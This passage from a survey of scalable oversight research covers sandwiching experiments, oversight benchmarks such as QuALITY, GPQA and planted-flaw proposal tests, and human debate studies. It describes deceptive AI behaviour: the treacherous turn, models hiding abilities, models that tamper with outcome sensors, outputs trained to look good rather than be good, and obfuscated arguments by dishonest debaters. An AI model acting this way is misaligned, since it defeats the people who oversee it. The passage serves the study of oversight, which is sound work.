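The label makes more sense from the non-experts' position. A doctor who gets poor medical advice notices and tries another prompt, but someone without medical training who sees two confident answers has no good way to tell which prompt produced the better one. A sandwiching experiment tests whether non-experts can do the hard part, which is recognizing the better prompt.

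The definition ignores why a model fails, so a careless prompt and a model that withholds information count as the same kind of failure. It also misses some cases that worry safety researchers. A model that answered well whenever people tested it, but would behave differently later, would count as aligned. A model that performed badly even after fine-tuning because it was hiding an ability would count as incapable. The classification also depends on the size of the intervention, since enough fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill. Samuel Bowman, the lead author, warned elsewhere in 2022 that many apparent alignment failures in the models of the time would really be gaps in capability.

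### The two loops

Bowman and colleagues divided the research into an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, non-experts try one approach after another until they are convinced that the model does the task well. The experts then compare the model's performance with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight technique and have non-experts run the inner loop again. They finish by judging whether any technique of that type is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

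As part of the test, the non-experts must decide when to stop. They might be satisfied once the model has given consistent, careful-sounding advice for a week. If the doctors then find that one answer in ten is dangerous, the technique has failed badly, because nobody in the inner loop knew about the dangerous answers. The eventual goal is a technique that works on the first attempt, without expert feedback, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

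Repeating the outer loop can make a technique look closer to that goal than it is, because the researchers learn something about what works on medical questions from each of the doctors' verdicts. After twenty rounds, the technique may owe its success to the doctors even if the non-experts never spoke to one. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, made a related point in 2021, saying that the experts' check is useful only if researchers do not try too many times. A fair final test would therefore use a new subject area.

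As of November 2022, no one had tried the full design. That month, Bowman and colleagues reported an experiment with a simplified version, which used questions with known answers in place of experts.

### From a successful test to stronger models

Sandwiching is supposed to tell researchers something about models that no expert can check. Cotra's argument for this has roughly four premises:

1. Current models already know or can do things that some people cannot check, so they pose a small version of the problem.
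2. With the right techniques, non-experts can get expert-quality work from such a model, and the techniques are not tricks that work in only one subject.
3. Experts can tell whether the non-experts succeeded.
4. Techniques that work in several subjects, for supervisors of differing ability, will keep working when a model is somewhat better than the best experts.

Researchers who read the proposal in 2021 objected to every step, though most also saw promise in it. Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, accepted "cautious relative optimism" as a description of his view.

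Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, doubted that a task like medical advice was a good place to start. He expected most of the effort to go into engineering specific to medicine, and thought researchers would learn more by working directly on getting a model to give people all the information it has learned. Cotra replied that the usefulness of the final model was only a sign that the researchers had chosen a hard enough problem, and that they could skip turning the model into a product. She also thought a call for "honest" models would lead people to fix mistakes that anyone could notice. Hubinger found this last point convincing but still worried about wasted engineering.

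Yudkowsky thought the larger problem was that nobody knew what GPT-3 was computing, or how to find its medical knowledge and make the model apply it. He was more hopeful about methods for looking inside a model than about methods that only put pressure on it from outside. He considered sandwiching a separate project, and in some ways a more ambitious one, because its goal is for non-experts to use a system that is good at finding convincing answers without being fooled by it. Experts who are harder to fool can check whether the non-experts were fooled. Cotra saw room for both kinds of work, and had emphasized sandwiching because it was concrete and made progress easy to recognize.

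John Wentworth, an independent researcher, argued that a model trained on human approval learns to produce work that looks good to people, whether or not it is good. He expected any project that measured its success entirely by human feedback to be useless at best, but he also expected such projects to produce the most impressive demonstrations, because training would have optimized their outputs to impress.

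Sandwiching interested Wentworth more than the rest of the proposal because it explicitly addresses this failure. If the non-experts have only trained a model to sound like a good doctor, real doctors may notice. But detecting the failure does not prevent it, and Wentworth gave an 80% probability that solving the sandwiching problem in a way that carries over between subjects would require major conceptual progress.

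Cotra did not have a finished technique. She expected the solution to combine several methods, such as having models explain technical terms or summarize relevant papers, splitting questions among many people, and finding better ways to separate labelers' good judgments from their mistakes. She also said that the models of 2021 might be too weak to help much. This makes a failed experiment hard to interpret, because the same technique might work with a more capable model.

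Another commenter worried that the task might be too easy, because a developer could train GPT-3 on a collection of expert medical advice. The rule against expert material excludes that solution. Cotra instead replied that imitation would not be enough where a model could do better than the people it learns from.

**Whether the experts are a good standard.** The same commenter suggested that training a model to give moral advice would require conceptual progress that medical advice does not. Cotra answered that the important dividing line was how hard it is for evaluators to tell what is going on, not whether the question is a moral one. The commenter replied that people agree far less about morality than about medicine, and that even moral experts disagree. If the non-experts oppose abortion and the experts support a right to it, it is hard to see why a technique should turn the first group's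 judgments into the second's. Cotra's dividing line does not cover this case, because people who understand all the facts can still disagree about abortion. Sandwiching seems best suited to questions on which the experts' advantage is knowledge or skill.

Experts can also be wrong about their own subject, so Cotra suggested checking their judgments against later events where possible. For example, researchers could compare a stock-picking model trained on analysts' feedback with one trained on how prices moved over the following year. She did not want developers to depend on outcomes when training much more capable models, because those models might tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure the outcomes.

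Cotra saw no particular reason why a technique that had worked at several levels of human ability should stop working as models went from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. Yudkowsky replied that a success might depend on conditions that held only in the experiment. The model might have been too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or researchers might have optimized its answers only lightly or tested it in situations very similar to those they trained it in. A far more capable system could break all of these conditions at once. Yudkowsky did not think this made the experiments useless, but he wanted researchers to list such conditions when they reported a success.

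An extreme case is the "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well during training because it recognizes that people are testing it, then causes harm once it no longer needs their approval. The doctors in a sandwiching experiment would approve of such a model because it would give good advice during the test. Cotra acknowledged this weakness but replied that few other kinds of research addressed the problem directly, that much of the risk from AI comes from more ordinary failures, and that weaker models would probably show milder forms of this behavior first, which researchers could study. Only the last reply supports extending the results to stronger models, and it depends on the milder forms appearing before models can conceal them.

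Cotra also suggested a test for models that are better than every expert. Researchers would give the same assistance to professional stock analysts and to ordinary people, and each group would train a model. If the assistance makes up for missing expertise, the two models should behave alike. That result would be encouraging, but it would also occur if the assistance misled both groups in the same way. The test's premise is plausible for the small steps in ability Cotra had in mind, but much less plausible for a system that can detect when people are testing it.

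### A weaker model in place of the non-experts

Sandwiching experiments with people usually take several weeks to set up, and a single question can occupy a participant for tens of minutes. In 2022 Bowman suggested trying out ideas faster by having a weaker language model play the non-expert, which he called "artificial sandwiching". For instance, a small model could judge a debate between two larger ones about an exam question, or a model that can take in only a short text could question one that has read a long document. Researchers could then test a new technique in a few hours. Later work on weak-to-strong generalization also used a weaker model as the supervisor.

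Two versions of the same model may differ only in ability, in which case the weaker one does best by accepting everything the stronger one says, and the experiment can't test oversight. Researchers can create a conflict by hand, as they do in debate by assigning one side the wrong answer. One commenter proposed doing this in chess, where a strong program would advise a weaker one but recommend a random move with some probability $p$. The weaker program should always follow the advice when $p=0$, and the advice is worthless when $p=1$. For values in between, researchers could measure how well the weaker program learns to use the good advice. They could also replace the random moves with subtly losing ones, which would be closer to deliberate deception.

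Another commenter thought the interesting part of the original design, getting a person's goals across to the model, was missing. A judge who picks between two given answers has little need to convey goals. Bowman still prioritized experiments with people and saw artificial ones mainly as a way to find techniques worth trying with human participants.

### Cotra's later view

In 2022 Cotra argued that developers who trained very powerful models with simple methods based on human feedback would probably lose control of them. When a reader asked whether she had given up on sandwiching, her earlier proposal, she replied that she was still fairly optimistic about it. She had deliberately analyzed naive training strategies, and thought careful versions of debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling could make a significant difference. Researchers could use sandwiching to test these techniques.

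She was less sure how to test a model's motives, and said in a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, that she did not yet know what tests would convince her that a model was deeply motivated not to escape human control. Doctors can confirm that non-experts got good medical advice from a model, but this reveals little about why the model gave it.

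## Building questions with known answers that judges cannot easily check

A sandwiching experiment that uses an answer key instead of experts needs questions that meet three conditions: the experimenter knows the right answer, the judge cannot find it alone, and the model can help. Such questions are unusual, though it is easy to meet any two of the conditions. If the experimenter writes a random number on a card, she knows it and the judge does not, but no model can help. A model may be able to help with an open problem in biology that the judge cannot solve alone, but nobody has the answer needed to score the judge's verdict. If the question is 7 times 8, the experimenter knows the answer and a model could supply it, but the judge can work it out alone.

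### Criteria for a good task

A follow-up to Cotra's proposal turned these demands into four criteria for choosing a project:

- **A trustworthy measure of success**, based on expert judgments or some other ground truth.
- **A model that can do better than the labelers.** Researchers can check this, at some expense, by training a model directly on the trustworthy measure.
- **Room to improve.** Simple methods, such as training on the labelers' own ratings, should fall well short of what the model could do. The main reason should be that the training signal is wrong, not that the model is weak. Ideally, a larger model would do no better.
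- **A plan of attack**, meaning a simple approach that researchers expect to take the model beyond the labelers' own level.

The same follow-up graded an example in which a model answers questions about a document that nearly fills its context window, while each labeler sees only snippets of about 200 tokens. The example scored 5 out of 5 for its measure of success, because people who read the whole document can check the answers. It scored 3 for the model's advantage, because that advantage comes only from the artificial limit on the labelers. Suitable questions would also be hard to find. Supervision is too easy if one snippet contains the answer, and the models of the time might fail if the answer depends on several passages.

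Room to improve received the lowest grade, a 2, because a model trained only on documents short enough for the labelers to read in full might already do nearly as well on long ones. Larger models would also keep getting better without any new method of oversight.

The plan of attack got a 4. William Saunders, first author of the critique study, had suggested training one model to judge whether a snippet supports an answer, another to find the most convincing snippet, and a third to choose the answer with the best support. This method would fail when it takes several steps of reasoning to see that a passage matters. A snippet can also mislead out of context, as the request to marry the heroine did in the book study.

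### Four ways to create the gap

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) includes in its research agenda, AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, tests of tasks where "expertise, cost, or time" limits human evaluation. An experimenter has to recreate such a limit for the judge while escaping it herself. There are four main ways to do this:

| Method | Real situation it imitates | Where the likeness fails |
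|---|---|---|
| Limit the judge's reading time, or hide part of the text | Supervising work that is too long to read, such as a very large program | The judge understands the material, so one well-chosen quotation can settle the question |
| Choose judges without expertise | Supervising a model that has knowledge or concepts people lack | Human experts already know the answer, and the model may have learned it from their writing |
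| Plant a known flaw | Reviewing work that contains a mistake or sabotage | Someone chose the flaw, there is usually only one, and the judge may know that it is there |
| Use problems that a program can check | Approving work whose success will show only later | Developers could train the model on the program's verdicts and do without the judge |

Time limits are the easiest way to make answers hard for judges to check. The experimenter can adjust the difficulty by changing how many minutes judges get, and anyone who reads the full text becomes an expert on it. But a judge who is short of time is much better off than one who lacks the necessary concepts. The first can check a quotation as soon as she sees it, whereas a person without medical training may read a correct passage about a drug and still not know whether it applies to the patient.

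An experimenter who plants a flaw in a piece of work has a known answer without having to find every other mistake. The misleading summaries in the critique study worked this way. Results from this method apply most directly to the kinds of flaws people think to plant. Programs provide the most reliable ground truth, as in the synthetic tasks Saunders and colleagues used.

Experimenters can combine these methods. McAleese and colleagues did so with competition problems, using automatic tests as the answer key and limiting the contractors' time.

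### How QuALITY was built

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) at New York University built *QuALITY*, the most influential test based on a time limit, to measure how well language models understand long texts. At the time, most of the best models could process only a few hundred words. To make sure the questions required real reading, the researchers tested how well people could answer them in a hurry, which also made the collection useful for oversight experiments.

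The QuALITY dataset has 381 texts. About three quarters are stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s, and the rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction. The texts average 5,159 tokens, counting both words and punctuation marks, so a typical text has roughly 4,000 words.

The researchers hired 22 freelance writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers were assigned to each text, and each of them read all of it and wrote ten questions with four possible answers. Writers earned a bonus for each question that hurried readers got wrong and careful readers got right. This discouraged questions that anyone could answer by searching for a keyword and questions that were difficult only because they were unclear. The writers worked in rounds and received detailed feedback after each.

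One resulting question is how a woman named Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. The right answer is that she regrets reacting before watching all of it. A search for "Chevrolet" should find the advertisement quickly, but someone who reads only about her first reaction could believe a wrong option, that the advertisement's glorification of the military upsets her.

Every question then went through two tests:

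1. **A speed test, which readers should fail.** Five people saw the question and its options. When they pressed a button, the text appeared for 40 seconds, during which they could skim it or search for words. It then disappeared, and they had 5 more seconds to answer. They earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Bonuses averaged $1.03 for ten questions, so people got about half of them right.
2. **An untimed test, which readers should pass.** Three to five people read the whole text and answered all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. They also marked whether each question had a single best answer. They earned a bonus when both responses matched the majority's.

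The ground truth was the majority answer among the careful readers and the question's writer, which differed from the writer's own answer for about 4% of questions. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most careful readers found unclear, leaving 6,737 of 7,620. Questions that most of the five hurried readers answered incorrectly formed a subset called HARD.

| | All questions | HARD | Others |
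|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 6,737 | 3,360 | 3,377 |
| Majority of three new careful readers correct | 93.5% | 89.1% | 97.0% |
| Best model score in the study | 55.4% | 46.7% | – |
| Best model that saw only the question and options | 43.3% | 38.2% | – |

The scores for careful readers come from a sample of 367 questions. The whole process cost $9.10 per question, or about $61,000.

Pang and colleagues measured how well people answered with 40 seconds and with an hour, a large difference in time that few other tests have covered at both ends. But the HARD label is imprecise. A question qualifies if up to two of the five hurried readers got it right, so those readers could have scored as high as 40% on this subset. If each of them had an even chance of answering a question correctly, luck decided whether it counted as HARD.

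A model that had never seen the story scored 43%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the answer options contain clues. A judge who scores in the low forties may therefore have learned nothing from the text or from anyone who quoted it to her.

HARD questions did not usually require the whole story. Careful readers rated about 26% of them as needing at least a third of the text, compared with 22% of other questions. They rated nearly a fifth of HARD questions as needing only a sentence or two, though readers often disagreed on all these ratings. Questions that need so little text are hard because the relevant passage is hard to find. They suit experiments in which a model helps by finding evidence, but they do little to test whether the judge can follow a complicated argument.

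The answer key is also imperfect. On about one HARD question in nine, at least two of three new readers with unlimited time disagreed with it. When a helper persuades a judge to choose an answer marked wrong in the key, that answer is occasionally correct.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes per QuALITY question, much less than the 15 to 30 minutes they thought a story would take to read. Without help, the participants averaged 49%, about the same as the original hurried readers scored in 40 seconds, although Bowman's participants were different people and answered only 100 questions.

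### Exam questions

Bowman and colleagues also wanted a test that judges could not pass just by taking more time. They used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. Most of the questions come from practice tests for high-school, university and professional exams. A judge who has never studied the subject can read a question in seconds and still have no idea of the answer. This is closer to Cotra's medical example than a story read under a time limit, and researchers don't have to write the questions or the answer key themselves.

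MMLU was made for testing models and has several weaknesses as a test of people. As far as Bowman and colleagues knew, they were the first to have people answer the questions. They found recurring formatting errors in their trials, and MMLU's maintainers corrected the most systematic ones in August 2022, shortly before the experiment. Nobody had measured how well experts do. The 90% that Bowman and colleagues used for comparison was the MMLU team's guess at what a committee of experts would score.

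MMLU also includes questions that judges can answer on their own. Many of its questions need specialized knowledge, but the participants averaged 57% without help, and a weighted vote among them reached 66%. The model also scored 57% when simply asked for the answer, so by that measure it was no better than the people it was supposed to help. On QuALITY, by contrast, it scored 59% and they scored 49%. The model could still have been useful on MMLU, since people and models can get different questions right, and more elaborate prompting raised its score to 66%. But MMLU only loosely fits the case of a model that is more capable than novices and less capable than experts.

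Bowman and colleagues also noted that multiple-choice questions, the format of both tests, are common on the web, so the model had already had some training on this kind of task. This limits what the tests can show, because oversight will matter most when people ask a model for something quite unlike its training.

GPQA, published in 2023, widened the gap in expertise and measured the accuracy of both experts and non-experts. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Other specialists in the same fields answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered only 34% correctly, although they could use the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Their score was not far above guessing, so looking things up did not make up for the missing expertise. Such difficult questions also make the answer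 key less certain, because when specialists miss a third of them, it is harder to be sure that the mistakes are theirs and not the question writer's.

### How these tests stop working

Models can overtake the experts on a question set, as happened with GPQA in 2024. The answer key may still be correct, but a judge who accepts everything the model tells her then does better than one who thinks for herself. The experiment therefore rewards deference and is a poor test of oversight.

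This has happened quickly in mathematics. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* traces the tests from grade-school arithmetic through competition problems to FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days. Models took about three years to pass 90% on the arithmetic problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31.3% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, reports a score of 98%.

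Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data. A model may then have memorized the right answer, so its help will look more reliable than it would on a new problem. Pang and colleagues kept the answers to their test set private, but this prevents only the most direct form of leakage. A model may still have been trained on the stories the questions are about, and on what others have written about them.

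Some judges can answer the questions without help. In the 2022 experiment, each test had five participants, one of whom did far better unaided than the others. The top scorer on MMLU got 84%, while the other four averaged 57%. The top scorer on QuALITY got 89%, while the others averaged 49%. Both also beat the model's best score. Bowman and colleagues could not rule out cheating, but thought these two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading.

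They excluded both people from the results because sandwiching assumes that the judge lacks something the model can provide. This is defensible, but it removes people the model was least likely to help, which makes its help look more widely useful. Screening participants with separate questions would avoid choosing them by the scores the experiment is meant to measure.

### Planted flaws in research proposals

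By 2026, researchers were also building such tests to find out whether models can act as judges. If AI systems do more AI research, someone has to decide which of their proposed experiments are sound, and developers would like models to do at least part of this. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) used planted flaws to test whether models can make these judgments.

The starting material was 981 papers that leading machine learning conferences had chosen for special presentation. A language model extracted the details of one experiment from a paper and rewrote them as a proposal of about 1,000 words. It then planned a single flaw in the method and edited the proposal to include it. The edit typically changed 2% of the text, or about 20 words. The most common kind of flaw made the experiment change something else along with the factor under study, so nobody could tell which of them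 caused the result.

Further automatic checks removed pairs in which the edit made no real difference to the experiment, could not be recognized as a flaw without the original paper, or left clues in the wording. The researchers also removed pairs that were easy for a group of models, leaving 1,858 pairs.

The original proposal does not have to be perfect for this to work. It only has to be sounder than the altered copy, so the researchers know the answer without having to settle whether the experiment is good overall. They also benefit from the fact that planting a flaw is easier than finding one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the flaws, but when it later had to pick the sounder proposal, it chose the original in both possible orders for only 43% of the pairs. (The removal of easy pairs accounts for some of this.)

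A model had to choose the original both when it came first and when it came second, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The strongest models did much better than that but were still unreliable:

- Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of pairs.
- Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 79.6% of the pairs it answered, but it declined about 8% of them.
- When models were right in only one order, it was usually the one with the original first. Ebadian and colleagues had no clear explanation for this.

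Models often noticed the altered detail and then excused it. One model recognized that a proposal leaked information it should have withheld, but gave it credit for disclosing the leak. Another objected to leaving failed cases out of a success rate when it saw the proposals in one order, but praised the same choice when the order was reversed. People who supervise models by reading their explanations could easily accept either argument.

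Two variations show how much the format helps the judge. On a set of harder pairs, models were more accurate when told that one of the proposals contained a deliberate flaw, and naming the type of flaw helped further. A real supervisor gets neither hint and usually has no matching sound version to compare with. When models rated each proposal separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 scored the original higher than the altered copy in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model did worse rating proposals separately than comparing them side by side.

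Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs and judged 166 valid. Because this sample overrepresented difficult pairs, Ebadian and colleagues adjusted the figure and estimated that 86% of the whole collection is valid. Among pairs that three leading models had all missed, the reviewers accepted only 52 of 79. For most of the rejected pairs, they agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it clearly made the experiment worse.

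A doubtful answer key also makes a test less useful as models improve, because a growing share of their remaining "errors" will be disagreements with the key. Opus 5's 22% failure rate on pairs therefore probably overstates how many real flaws it missed in this format. But the format is much easier than reviewing a real proposal, which may have several interacting weaknesses, so the scores are still an optimistic guide to practical reliability.

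The reviewers knew that each pair contained an altered proposal, and the differences were highlighted for them. Their answers therefore check the answer key, and the study doesn't measure how well unaided people would do. To limit leaks, the researchers publicly released only some of the pairs and included a marker string that can reveal whether a model has trained on the files. It is harder to keep models from training on the original papers, which are public. One model claimed to remember what a paper had done, but its account was wrong and it chose the altered proposal.

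### Expert opinion as ground truth

A planted flaw can show that one version of a proposal is less sound than another, but not which of two sound proposals is more worth carrying out. For such questions, experimenters may have nothing better than expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the opinions of ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience.

The researchers rated 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four people scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, when one person preferred one proposal to another, researchers outside that person's pair agreed only 53% of the time, which is about chance.

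Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgments made with strong confidence after discussion. They then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the answer key 77% of the time on the final 92 pairs. For 50 of these pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%.

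The recorded discussions help explain the disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct these mistakes. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and another 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. The majority is not necessarily right on such matters.

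Fable 5 agreed with the key 60% of the time, slightly better than chance, and the other models were close to guessing. Fable 5 agreed on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, so it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' scores on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

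A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance, because the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. The time estimate is right, because each researcher had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for 15 proposals. Better conditions might change both scores.

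The main limitation, which more time would not remove, is that a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. The test can show that a model falls short of experts or could replace some of their feedback, but not that it has surpassed them, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight. The filtering also removed the close decisions on which experts disagree, where a supervisor would most want help.

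### Waiting for the outcome

Another option is to carry out the proposals. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) cites earlier research in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's, but this advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas. Even experts' advance opinions can therefore be a poor ground truth.

Kanke gave six models seven recent papers and had them propose 415 small experiments. For each experiment, the model set a threshold and predicted whether the result would pass it. Separate AI agents then tried to run every experiment, including those the models had ranked last. The oldest paper had appeared only about two months before the study, so the models had little follow-up work to find and repeat.

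The models' predictions were better than using the average success rate. A model's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable one more often than a random pick would be, but there was no clear evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had written down first. Three AI auditors decided which experiments were valuable, so this part of the ground truth was again opinion.

Even the measured outcomes needed interpretation. Four groups of proposals each contained a test of the same hypothesis, and reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three of the tests had a threshold of 5 percentage points and counted as successes, while the fourth had a threshold of 8 points and counted as a failure. An experiment produces a result that judges could not have looked up, but someone still has to decide beforehand which results will count as a success.

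### When nobody has the answer key

If models keep improving, experimenters may find it hard to write difficult questions or confirm the answers. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* proposes a way to compare models in that situation. One model writes a question and its own answer, and the question is used only if the other models fail to show a fault in the question or the answer. A second model then answers the question, and the first may claim a specific error in that answer. A panel of models votes on the claim, and if the vote is not unanimous, people decide. An answer counts as correct unless an error in it is established.

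Judges never have to evaluate a whole solution. They might be asked only whether a particular counterexample disproves a particular step, which they can often determine even if the full proof is too hard for them. The approach suits mathematics and programming, where a short demonstration can usually expose a mistake, but is much less suitable for questions of taste or interpretation.

In sandwiching, however, experts or an answer key can reveal a mistake that convinced everyone in the experiment. This method loses that advantage as a test of oversight, because a mistake that every critic misses becomes part of the ground truth.

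## Whether opposing arguments and quotations help judges short of time

In 2022, researchers at New York University ran two experiments on one part of debate. They tested whether judges with too little time to read a story answer questions about it more accurately after seeing arguments for both possible answers. People wrote all the arguments and no language model took part, so the experiments tested whether the format helps human judges, not how well the models of the time could argue.

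### One argument for each answer

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (April 2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested a single round of arguments. They took questions from a draft of QuALITY and kept two options for each, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for one option per question. Each argument had at most 500 characters (roughly 80 words) and came with one to three quotations from the story. For each judge who chose their option, writers earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

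The final collection has 2,944 arguments about 112 passages, and half of the arguments are for wrong answers. One question asks what showed the humility of a retired space pilot named Si. The right answer is that he did not realize people in a fashionable bar would consider him a celebrity. The opposing writer had to defend the wrong answer, which was Si's behavior at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer quoted a real line from the story about how Si would have preferred a more tangible reward, but that line hardly shows humility.

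The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds with the story for each question. In one condition they had only the story, which they could skim or search. In another they also saw the quotations chosen by both writers, and could click on one to jump to its place in the story. In a third they saw the arguments as well. Accuracy depended partly on why the researchers had picked the wrong option:

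| Who had found the wrong option tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised judges' accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the arguments did not raise it further, and judges did slightly worse with them in all three groups of questions.

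### Counter-arguments and more time

A single round of debate has no rebuttals, which are supposed to expose lies. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added them in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (October 2022), using new writers to attack the existing arguments. Judges answered each question twice, once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments. As before, a comparison condition gave judges the story and quotations without arguments.

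This time there were 16 judges, the better-performing half of the 32 people in a trial. They had five minutes per judgment, a limit the researchers based on the trial. There, three quarters of these 16 people's first judgments took at most 101 seconds, and three quarters of their final judgments, made with the story open, took at most 195 seconds.

Judges could also abstain. At first, a confident right answer earned 60 cents, an abstention earned 15 cents and a confident wrong answer cost 60 cents, so answering paid off for a judge who was at least 60% sure. The researchers later changed the amounts so that it paid off only from 75%. In the table, the first number in each pair is for judges without arguments and the second is for judges with them:

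| Reward for abstaining | Judgment | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | First | 74.8% / 72.8% | 17.1% / 20.4% | 8.0% / 6.8% |
| Weak | Second | 74.8% / 72.2% | 17.5% / 20.7% | 7.7% / 7.1% |
| Strong | First | 63.3% / 60.6% | 13.7% / 13.3% | 23.0% / 26.1% |
| Strong | Second | 66.7% / 64.7% | 13.7% / 13.3% | 19.6% / 22.0% |

Leaving out abstentions, the researchers found no significant effect of the arguments, the counter-arguments or the payments on accuracy. With the weak reward, judges who saw the first arguments were right in 78% of the cases they answered, and judges who did not were right in 81%. With the strong reward, both groups were right in 82%. Sixteen judges are too few to rule out a small benefit, but arguments did not increase the share of correct answers in any of the four comparisons.

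### Why the arguments added so little

Poor writing does not obviously explain the result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments from the second experiment for how close they came to the best possible case, and the averages were all above 7 out of 10. Between 85% and 90% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. However, the raters were the project's own staff, and they judged quality within a format that allowed only a few sentences. Longer arguments might have done better.

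Time pressure does little to explain the judges' results. In trials for the first experiment, accuracy was almost the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and judges shown quotations typically finished in under a minute. Giving judges five minutes in the second experiment made no clear difference.

Many judges distrusted the arguments. Of the 91 who answered a survey after the first experiment, 51 said they used the arguments, while 21 said they ignored them from the start or stopped using them after finding them misleading. Judges who read the arguments did not score significantly higher than those who did not, which suggests that the arguments did not help. Judges who said they read the quotations did score higher than those who did not.

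The most convincing explanation is that the quotations already gave judges most of the evidence a debate is supposed to bring out. Each writer had chosen them in order to win, so judges in the comparison condition saw the evidence that a supporter of each answer considered strongest. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) later found a similar pattern with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The model was more accurate when it saw only quotations than when it also saw arguments, because free prose made the wrong side more persuasive. The two New York experiments therefore show only that judges did no better when a few sentences of argument were added to quotations that advocates had selected, which is weaker evidence against debate than their titles suggest.

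The type of question may also have affected the results. Some questions asked for interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and the researchers thought both answers to these could be defensible. An opponent can refute a false statement about the plot by quoting one line of the story, but there may be no line that settles a question about mood.

### Models that show their sources

Other researchers were already training models to supply quotations. OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with passages attached from the pages it found. DeepMind's GopherCite, from March 2022, supported each answer with a word-for-word quotation. Labelers saw the sources when they rated the answers, so they could check a claim against a passage instead of researching the subject themselves.

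Showing labelers a supporting quotation makes their task easier because they judge whether the source supports the answer, not whether the answer is true. But a source can support a false answer, as GopherCite's developers acknowledged. For example, an advertising slogan supports the answer that Red Bull gives you wings. The model also selects the evidence for its own answer, and a labeler who sees one supporting passage does not learn what the other pages said. In the New York experiments, by contrast, someone with a reason to disagree chose half of the quotations.

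### Flaws that neither side can find

An opponent can correct a misleading argument only by finding what is wrong with it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates between people about physics problems in which opponents often failed to do this. A dishonest debater could build a long argument for a wrong answer, and both debaters would know it contained a mistake, but neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

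They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is provably not prime but nobody had factored. Suppose a debater denies that it has any prime factors. He picks a number $X$ of suitable size and makes two claims, that there is no prime factor below $X$ and that there is none above it. His opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but not which, so she can tell the judge only that there is a mistake somewhere. If she could always identify the false claim, she could find a factor by repeating the exercise with other values of $X$.

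The trick works for any false conclusion $F$. The debater picks a statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then supports each claim with two more in the same way, so each round doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one.

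The judge cannot reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. A dishonest opponent can answer a long honest argument by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere, just as an honest opponent would answer an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to distrust the factoring example, since finding factors is clearly harder than proving that they exist. They saw no similar warning sign in their physics problems, and believed a debater could build an obfuscated argument for each one. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough that a few mistakes would not matter.

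This undermines the hope behind the complexity result of Irving and colleagues, who assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could therefore always find the false claim.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by changing what the opponent has to do:

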